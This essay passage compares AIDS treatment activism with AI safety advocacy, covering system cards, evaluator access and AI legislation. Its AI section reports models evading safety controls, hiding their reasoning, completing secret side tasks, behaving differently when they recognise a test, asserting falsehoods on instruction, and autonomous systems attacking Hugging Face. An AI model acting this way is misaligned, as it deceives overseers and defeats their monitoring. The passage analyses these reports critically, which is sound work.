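The same limits apply to a July 2025 study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Martha Eckey, a pharmacist with ME/CFS, asked 3,925 people with that illness or long COVID how they had fared on more than 150 treatments, and she analysed the answers with researchers at Harvard and Stanford. People with the two conditions gave very similar ratings, which suggests the conditions have something in common. But anyone who tries a dozen remedies during an illness that comes and goes will credit some of them for improvements that would have happened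 anyway, so the ratings are best used for choosing which treatments to test.

Paxlovid, an antiviral drug, shows why the testing matters. Many patients suspected that the virus persisted in their bodies. Some said the drug had helped them, but two randomised trials of a 15-day course, at Stanford in 2024 and Yale in 2025, found no benefit over placebo. A longer course might still work.

### The activists who denied HIV

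ACT UP/San Francisco split in 1990, and most of the members who worked on treatment left to form a second chapter, ACT UP/Golden Gate. By the mid-1990s, newcomers led by David Pasquarelli and Michael Bellefountaine had taken over what remained of the original chapter. They told people with HIV that the virus was harmless and that the drugs killed them, and they disrupted other AIDS groups' meetings. The Golden Gate chapter eventually gave up the ACT UP name to avoid confusion between the two.

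Their scientific authority was Peter Duesberg, a distinguished virologist at Berkeley, who argued that recreational drugs and AZT caused AIDS. In the early 1990s, someone who read widely could find apparent support for his view. AZT was toxic and did not prolong life when taken early, researchers could not explain how the virus destroyed the immune system, and respected AIDS doctors such as Joseph Sonnabend shared his doubts about HIV.

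But researchers had already put Duesberg's theory to a fair test. In 1993 Martin Schechter and colleagues reported on 715 gay men in Vancouver whom they had followed for a median of more than eight years. Of these, 365 had HIV and 350 did not, and men in both groups had used recreational drugs. The researchers recorded 136 cases of AIDS. If HIV played no part in AIDS, about 69 cases should have been among the men with HIV and 67 among the rest, but all 136 were among the men with HIV. The odds against this by chance are greater than 10³⁹ to one.

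Pasquarelli died in 2004 at the age of 36, and Bellefountaine in 2007 at 41. Both had HIV.

### Why some went wrong

Expert correction clearly helped the treatment activists, who could argue with the government's statisticians. A lack of it explains the failures less well. Mbeki had a panel of experts, and Pasquarelli lived in a city full of AIDS researchers. The PACE patients got almost no help from the trial's investigators but found statisticians elsewhere. People seem to need correction from someone who knows the subject and whom they are willing to believe, and by the late 1990s the San Francisco group believed every AIDS researcher had been bought.

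Deferring to the scientific consensus would have saved Mbeki and Pasquarelli from error, but it would also have led healthy Americans with HIV to start AZT in 1990 and Matthees to accept the recovery rates in a leading trial. Credentials can mislead too, as they did in Duesberg's case. Collins and Evans make this point with Martin Fleischmann, an eminent chemist who kept believing in cold fusion after nearly everyone else had given it up.

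The state of the evidence matters more, because outsiders can correct experts only where the experts have left a question unsettled or made a poorly justified choice. In 1989 AIDS researchers had not thought hard about entry criteria, and the PACE investigators later changed a definition without a good reason. But by 1993 the cause of AIDS was settled. A beginner can't easily tell whether a question is settled, and the Vancouver figures were no harder to understand than the AZT trial's.

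The clearest trait the successful groups shared was a willingness to be proved wrong by a test. Delaney's group followed its uncontrolled Compound Q study with a randomised one, and Harrington's group turned against early approval when trial results disappointed them. The PACE patients judged the therapies by a definition the investigators had written before the trial, so nobody could accuse the patients of choosing one to suit their case. HIV denialists, by contrast, explained away each new result. This difference is easier to see afterwards than at the time, but one can ask people in advance what finding would change their minds. The Women's Caucus members who opposed ACTG 076 might have struggled to answer, although they were otherwise among ACT UP's most effective campaigners.

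Personal experience can make a bad theory hard to give up. Collins and colleagues give the example of parents who believed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused their children's autism, after the doctor Andrew Wakefield proposed a link in 1998. Many had seen the first signs soon after the injection. This would happen even with a harmless vaccine. If 600,000 children have the vaccine each year, one in 100 is autistic, and the times when parents first notice signs are spread evenly over the following twelve months, about 500 families a year will notice them within a month of the injection. These parents are right about the timing, but only a comparison with unvaccinated children can show that it is a coincidence.

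Stopping AZT was equally misleading, because the nausea and anaemia went away within weeks while the virus's damage could take years to show. An activist who was wrong about an entry rule found out much sooner, by seeing whether the trial enrolled enough patients.

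## Could AI safety advocates without technical training learn enough, 2023 to 2026?

AIDS activists usually began with one trial's protocol and then learned the science behind it. AI safety advocates can begin with AI companies' safety frameworks and system cards. A company uses its safety framework to list the dangerous abilities it will test for and the level at which it will add protections. It uses a system card to report how a new model did on the tests. A reader can compare the two, much as patients compared the PACE trial's results with its original definition of recovery.

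The comparison is usually less exact for AI models. The PACE plan required a physical function score of at least 85, so anyone could see that 60 was lower. Many thresholds for AI models are written as descriptions, such as a model being able to replace a rare kind of expert, and the company decides whether its own results fit.

### What a beginner can find in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is about 210 pages long. Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies, and Fable and Mythos are the same language model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. In 1987 Project Inform gave its readers a list of questions to ask about a drug study, and a similar list works here:

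| Question | Answer in the system card |
|---|---|
| What did the company test? | Seven areas, among them catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) |
| Who ran the tests? | Mostly Anthropic, with outside groups for some |
| Which version did they test? | Mythos for the model's underlying abilities, Fable for what ordinary users get |
| What are the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons? | CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. CB-2: it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one |
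| What did the company conclude? | The model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, a judgement held "with some uncertainty" |
| Has its view of any risk changed? | Yes: it now rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low instead of very low |

A beginner could answer all of these from the summary and the first few pages. Some of the results also raise questions that a reader could ask without technical knowledge.

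In one test, a version of the model without the usual safeguards planned and ran a covert influence campaign against simulated people. Its score fell in the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top to be told apart, and because the targets weren't human. A treatment activist would have recognised the simulated people as a kind of surrogate marker, since success with them may not mean success with real people. Anthropic's caution is therefore reasonable, but the same objection applies to low scores. If a low score would have reassured Anthropic, a high one should worry it at least a little, and a reader can fairly ask what result would show that a model had crossed the threshold.

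Anthropic also reports that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked. The number of cases depends on how many outputs that was. If it checked 100 million, there could have been nearly 10,000.

The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. But Anthropic says in the same summary that this model is among the best it has tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the lack of detected deception less reassuring.

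### Where careful reading is not enough

Judging the CB-2 decision requires knowledge of biology. In November Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.2, and reported an exercise in which teams used it on problems involving rare earths and bacteriophages. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Of the 16 people on the bacteriophage problem, 13 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model.

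Someone who had studied AIDS trials would notice that this last figure counts opinions, and that a comparison with teams working without the model would have provided better evidence. But only a biologist could judge whether the graders were right about feasibility, or how much better a report would have to be before it was dangerous.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and has reviewed many system cards, quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and agrees that the model fell short of CB-2. He complains that Anthropic did not make clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Trial statisticians insist on settling this kind of question before they see any results.

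Outsiders cannot check some other claims, however much they know. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters because AI that helps to build better AI could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

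The public statement was true to Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold. Outside evaluators at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, found this out because Anthropic had shown them the private version. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

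According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's own estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of ability had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the increase.

A reader can use these figures to check a claim in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic wrote in September that its measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". If 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then AI alone has multiplied the rate by about 1.7, and the claim holds. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 2.4, and the claim fails. The word "AI-attributable" therefore matters a great deal, and a reader needs only percentages to understand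 why.

But outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent. METR called it substantially uncertain, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a real danger if faster development is the problem, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's conclusion.

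An earlier review shows how skill and access work together. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model, in which it had counted one missing answer as a "no". Recognising this error takes no training, but only someone with access to the answers could find it.

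METR's other objections did require some statistics. For example, it thought the survey was too small. If none of 20 people surveyed says yes, the true share who would could still be as high as 14 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard. METR also drew on its own research into how badly people judge such questions. It found the report's evidence inadequate but accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

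### Outsiders who found gaps

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, cheema (2026) looked for what Anthropic had left out of the system card for Mythos 5.2. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, just as a trial participant may behave differently at the clinic than at home.

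Anthropic had examined the model's internal workings during a set of test conversations. In 43 per cent of them, it found signs that the model had recognised it was being tested and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 per cent. cheema's main complaint was that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the change was for better or worse.

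A made-up example shows why the missing estimate matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of all test conversations, but never in the 43 per cent where it recognises a test. It then misbehaves in about 3.5 per cent of the others, and that figure would be the better guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. If recognising a test makes no difference to its behaviour, the original 2 per cent is the better guide. The 3.5 per cent figure is also rough, because the conversations in which a model recognises a test may differ from the rest in other ways. Tsiatis's comparison between AZT patients whose CD4 counts rose and those whose counts did not had the same weakness.

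A self-taught reader could find this gap and ask for the missing number, but producing it takes specialists. Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested and then rerun the same conversation.

cheema's post attracted almost no attention on LessWrong. Mowshowitz has many more readers, and he objected to a different decision about the same model. He argued that Anthropic should have triggered its threshold for AI's effect on research, since METR had published its estimate only days before. He could make this argument from public documents, but only because METR had been inside the company.

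Neither writer is a clear example of a person without technical training, so their work shows what outsiders can do with a system card but not how much a beginner could do. Both also wrote after Anthropic had made its decisions, whereas the FDA's advisers saw the plan for ACTG 076 early enough for the researchers to change it. A system card normally appears with the finished model, so a good objection can improve only the next set of tests.

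### Courses, experts and AI tutors

A beginner today has more help than the members of ACT UP had in 1987. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit based in London, runs online courses in AI safety, some for people with no technical background. Thousands of people have taken these courses, in which students read assigned material and discuss it in small groups with a facilitator.

Some graduates go on to work in the field, but this is weak evidence of how much the courses taught them, because people who apply for a course on AI safety are often already planning such a career. Getting a job is also a poor measure of the skill an advocate needs, which is closer to finding the fault in a system card. A fair evaluation would need a comparison group, as it would for Project LEAD, the course for breast cancer advocates.

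AI safety advocates also have many more possible teachers than AIDS activists had. ACT UP's study group began with one chemist, Iris Long, and did not meet regularly with government statisticians for another two years. AI safety already has several organisations of technical experts, and many of them explain their work in public. METR, for example, publishes its reasoning as well as its conclusions, so someone who reads its review of the February survey will learn what to ask about the next one.

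AI systems can now explain a technical passage as many times as a reader likes. A chatbot could have immediately told Brenda Lein what each acronym in her foot-high stack of papers meant. But beginners have trouble noticing when a tutor is wrong. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 could not look anything up, it declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It therefore gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. It was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to assert something false when instructed to if it judged the harm to be low.

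A chatbot can still be a useful tutor despite these results. Asking it to explain a passage that the reader can then check is safer than asking it whether a company's safety claim is true. An advocate who asks Claude about Anthropic's claims is also consulting the company's own product, so it makes sense to ask a rival's model the same question. Advocates also still need someone as blunt as David Byar, whom an obliging chatbot can't replace.

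Some of this learning goes out of date quickly because the field moves so fast. Anthropic published system cards on 1 and 22 September 2026 and had published another by 11 November. Jim Eigo, by contrast, had only one approved HIV drug to learn about when he started. But system cards follow a similar order each time, and Mowshowitz has read so many that he now concentrates on what is new. Questions about sample size, comparison groups and thresholds will also stay useful after Mythos 5.1 is obsolete.

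### Who gets inside the companies

A system card mostly describes a finished model, but some of the worst problems may arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

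For this reason Apollo and others asked for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. In February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, with a few exceptions it notes, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions, but by November METR could no longer say this about Anthropic.

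Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It says evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, and should not own shares in the company. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

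The terms differ between evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for those two organizations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

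| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | People OpenAI has approved |
| Time | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject of first work | How much AI speeds up AI research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Material in agreed sensitive categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, and anything learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
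| What the evaluator can always disclose | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions | What access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed |

METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. The right to describe the redactions matters because readers can use the description to judge how far to trust a conclusion they can't check.

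Anyone can check these terms without technical knowledge. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to plan a broader assessment for early 2027.

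The evaluators' independence is also open to question. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its office building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would usually have to step aside from an audit. But METR contradicted Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

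All the admitted organisations are specialists or professional consultants, and advocates have no places of their own. AIDS activists did get seats on the ACTG's committees, even though some were still learning the science. An advocate who studied for years might qualify to join METR, but would then work under METR's agreement and could publish only what that agreement allowed.

### How the conditions compare

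Anthropic likens embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, and Gyges likens them to auditors. Neither comparison involves patients or activists, so any lesson from ACT UP for AI safety is an inference. Some of the facts behind it come from the companies and evaluators themselves:

| Condition | AIDS trials, 1987 to 1991 | AI safety, 2026 | Basis for the AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|
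| Need for cooperation | Trials could not run without patients | A company can train and test a model without advocates | Inference |
| Evidence | Activists obtained trial plans and federal files | Companies withhold much of the most important evidence | METR, Transluce |
| Teachers | One chemist, then statisticians | Several organisations of experts, plus AI tutors | Inference from what they publish |
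| Pace | One approved drug against HIV until 1991 | Three system cards from one company in about ten weeks | Anthropic, Mowshowitz |
| Access | Activists sat on committees | Companies choose specialist evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI |

The first two rows probably matter most. When patients disliked a trial, fewer of them enrolled, and researchers had a reason to find out why. An AI company loses customers if enough people boycott it, but it can still run its tests. Altman made his promise after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, so companies do respond to some kind of pressure, and no one had to show first that they understood evaluation awareness.

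AI safety advocates have a harder time getting evidence than AIDS activists did, partly because AI companies are private and NIH is public. David Kirschenbaum used the Freedom of Information Act to get NIH's files, but the act does not cover private companies. Drug companies had secrets too, but they had to show the FDA their evidence before they could sell a drug. More study will not help an advocate read what an AI company has redacted from a report, and outside experts without access are in much the same position.

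The better supply of teachers also makes it harder for advocates to find something new. The AIDS activists found questions that the experts had neglected, such as whether people who tested negative for p24 should be able to join a trial. METR and Apollo already look for faults in AI companies' tests, so someone is more likely to have raised a newcomer's point before. Careful readers can still contribute, because the companies publish hundreds of pages at a time and there are few evaluators. METR's work at Anthropic that autumn took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

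AIDS activists also knew from experience, as researchers did not, which rules patients would accept and which they would break. Nobody has that kind of experience of an AI catastrophe, since none has happened, so advocates who fear one have to rely on the same tests and arguments as the experts. But people do have experience of more ordinary harms. Anthropic, for example, tests how its models respond to people who are thinking about suicide or who have an eating disorder. People who have lived through either could tell the company whether its test conversations resemble real ones, even without knowing how a language model works.

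## Do AI safety advocates need technical credibility, 2023 to 2026?

AI companies choose which outsiders to let in, but legislators have to hear from anyone who can vote. An advocate who wants a law may therefore need less technical knowledge than one who wants to judge a company's tests, though advocates disagree about how much less.

### The case for technical knowledge

Advocates who get the technology wrong give officials an easy reason to ignore everything else they say. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, worries about this. He predicts in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that allying with wider anti-AI groups would bring in passionate people with a "really bad" understanding of the situation. His example is the dispute over how much water data centres use.

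Some questions are also hard to judge without expertise. John James of AIDS Treatment News argued that anyone could understand a demand that the FDA release a drug, but that saying what NIH should study required knowledge of the science.

A demand to pause AI development is as easy to understand as a demand to release a drug. Most AI laws are more complicated because they have to specify which models they cover. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. These thresholds were in effect a surrogate marker for danger, and they could mislead as the CD4 count did. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in three years, which is well below the threshold, and it would be just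 as dangerous. An advocate who can't follow this argument will have trouble telling whether an amendment strengthens or weakens a bill.

ACT UP's protests worked partly because its members knew what they wanted. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters* (2025) calls this "imperative" for a group asking to be included in decisions. According to Michigan Public (2019), members worked out which policies and trial rules stood in their way, then demonstrated to make officials listen to their solutions.

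### The case against

Technical knowledge can help someone estimate a risk, but it doesn't settle whether to accept it. Suppose every expert agreed that a new AI system had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 50 per cent chance of curing most cancers. The experts would have no special authority to decide whether to build it, since everyone would bear the risk. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that people should weigh AI's risks and rewards in the public square as well as in the marketplace.

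The public seems to want debate about AI policy to include both science and values. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 Americans how much of the future debate should go to each. On average, respondents gave 57 per cent to the science and 42 per cent to the public's values.

Technical training is also a poor guide to who understands the safety arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate courses or professional experience in machine learning. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. A campaigner who has read about AI safety for a month may know this argument when an engineer doesn't.

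Advocates can also rely on other people's expertise. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it, and anyone can quote it to a politician. This works less well when eminent researchers disagree, because advocates then have to choose whom to quote.

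Legislative votes don't depend on advocates' technical skill. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. According to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, the provision's opponents included state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors. Their influence came mainly from their offices and their voters.

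### Five campaigns

Recent campaigns have involved people with very different kinds of standing:

| Campaign | Who argued for it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Scott Wiener, a state senator and lawyer; Encode, a youth group that a high-school student founded; the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | The legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
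| SB 53, California | Wiener and Encode again, with support from Anthropic | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Alex Bores, a state assembly member with a master's degree in computer science, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes |
| PauseAI's letter about Google | A protest group that anyone can join, and 60 British politicians | Google said it was keeping its commitments |
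| ControlAI's statement on superintelligence | Campaigners who brief politicians in person | More than 100 British politicians had signed by December 2025 |

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and pay for yearly audits. Both its supporters and its opponents had technical credibility. The opponents included the leading AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, as well as several large companies. Newsom's main stated objection was technical. He said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

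A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but asks much less of companies. They have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but they don't have to pay for audits. The objection to the threshold applied equally to both bills, so it probably wasn't why he vetoed SB 1047, and better technical arguments might not have saved it.

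Expertise did help between the two bills. After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of academics that included Li, one of the best-known critics of the first bill. They recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, and Newsom could then sign the second bill on their advice.

Bores could argue about the technology himself, while Wiener relied more on advisers. They ended up with similar laws because Hochul insisted on bringing the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Bores's degree did not protect his bill from a governor who wanted a weaker one, though two cases can't show that the degree made no difference.

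PauseAI's campaigners needed hardly any technical knowledge to write their letter. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had promised to publish information about the risks of its models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. The campaigners only had to compare the promise with those two dates, though judging the quality of the document was harder.

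ControlAI relies on other people's expertise. The statement it asks politicians to sign begins by citing warnings of extinction from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads. This approach has persuaded many politicians to sign a call for binding rules. But signing is easy, and the signatures don't show how many politicians would vote for a particular law once companies had objected to its details.

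### Whom people believe

In a late 2021 experiment, Schiff and Schiff (2024) worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, sending each legislator one of six messages chosen at random. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and a control message only described the think tank. The stories increased engagement by 30 per cent over the control message, and the expert information did no better than the stories.

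Engagement meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar, which is very different from voting for a bill. All the messages came from the same think tank, so legislators may have trusted the stories because of who sent them. The experiment suggests that a message doesn't have to be technical, but it can't show whether the messenger needs technical credibility.

Campaigners have long assumed that famous names help, and *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) passed on advice to mention credible people who had spoken about the danger, such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to focus groups of liberals and conservatives. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the quotations were fairly convincing to liberals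 but not to conservatives. In August the firm replaced them with a plain account of how OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face, and both groups found catastrophic risk much more plausible.

Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, and focus groups are small, so the Hugging Face story may not account for all of the improvement. The firm's other finding may be more useful to campaigners. People in the first round supported all six policies Engagious described, including government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

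Company leaders may also be especially weak messengers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in them. Other experts do somewhat better. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, people most often chose university AI researchers and international bodies as guides to AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. Working on AI may itself make a messenger less trusted. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that Americans rated AI scientists below climate scientists and scientists in general, mostly because they thought AI research was causing unintended harm.

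In the same Bryson Gillette survey, people who scored well on 16 questions about what AI can already do were more cautious about developing it. Among high scorers, 71 per cent thought companies should either never build AI that matches human experts or build it only after confirming that it is safe, compared with 45 per cent of low scorers. Part of this gap comes from the quiz itself. Some questions were about whether AI can deceive people or resist being shut down, and "yes" counted as correct, so people who already feared AI would tend to score well. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open than average to unrestricted development.

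A talk can quickly change the minds of people who come to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people at a Harvard event about a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among newcomers to the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates and a fifth lowered them, probably because they had heard the arguments before. The newcomers' response is encouraging for campaigners, but newcomers were also the least able to spot a bad argument.

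None of these studies changed only the messenger. A better experiment would give everyone the same message but randomly attribute it to an AI researcher, a professor or a parent with no technical training. If about 60 per cent of people support a bill, researchers would need about 1,500 people per messenger to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. That is an ordinary size for an opinion survey, but the experiment would be very hard to run with legislators because few of them answer surveys.

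### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

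Some of the coverage made him sound more specialised in safety than he was. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher. But The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gives his field as pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. He knew how to make models more capable, which is different from knowing whether anyone can control them.

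More senior people had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference, because by September most Americans opposed new data centres and were ready to believe the worst of the industry. He adds that a claim can spread simply because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true.

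Credentials don't explain why Coxon reached so many more people than Hinton or Leike. But everyone in Lichtenberg's comparison was an insider, so it can't show that an outsider would have done as well. Only insiders could support Coxon's main claim, which was about what his colleagues believed. He had worked beside them, and he gave up his shares in the company when he left. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then publicly confirmed the claim and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. The writer Cal Newport found Hubinger's statement more shocking than Coxon's post. No amount of study would have let an outsider offer such evidence, but it shows only that Anthropic's researchers are frightened and doesn't establish whether their fears are justified.

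Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of Congress who responded within three days by calling for urgent action, but House leaders showed little sign of hurry. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon's technical standing therefore did not protect him from the dismissal that Nguyen fears uninformed activists will face.

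Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do, a weakness that ACT UP had worked hard to avoid. Members of Congress made proposals instead, from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. The New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills, invited Coxon to testify on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

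### Inside work or a mass movement

AI safety advocates were already arguing about whether to seek this kind of public attention. For years most of them preferred to work quietly with companies and officials. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, still thinks a popular movement would be a mistake. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He also expects a movement that takes on everyone's complaints to stop campaigning about the risk of extinction, because other issues draw bigger crowds.

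Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, answers that Congress will pass something on AI anyway, and that organised voters will shape it. John Sherman, who runs GuardRail Now, wants advocates to start with people's worries about their children, their jobs and nearby data centres. Sherman, who spent decades in television and video, says editing in Adobe Premiere is "about as technical as I get".

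Some evidence supports Leicht's worry. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs or mental health. Anger about one AI issue also doesn't automatically carry over to another. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed largely the same Americans twice, about four months apart (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Opposition to a local data centre rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

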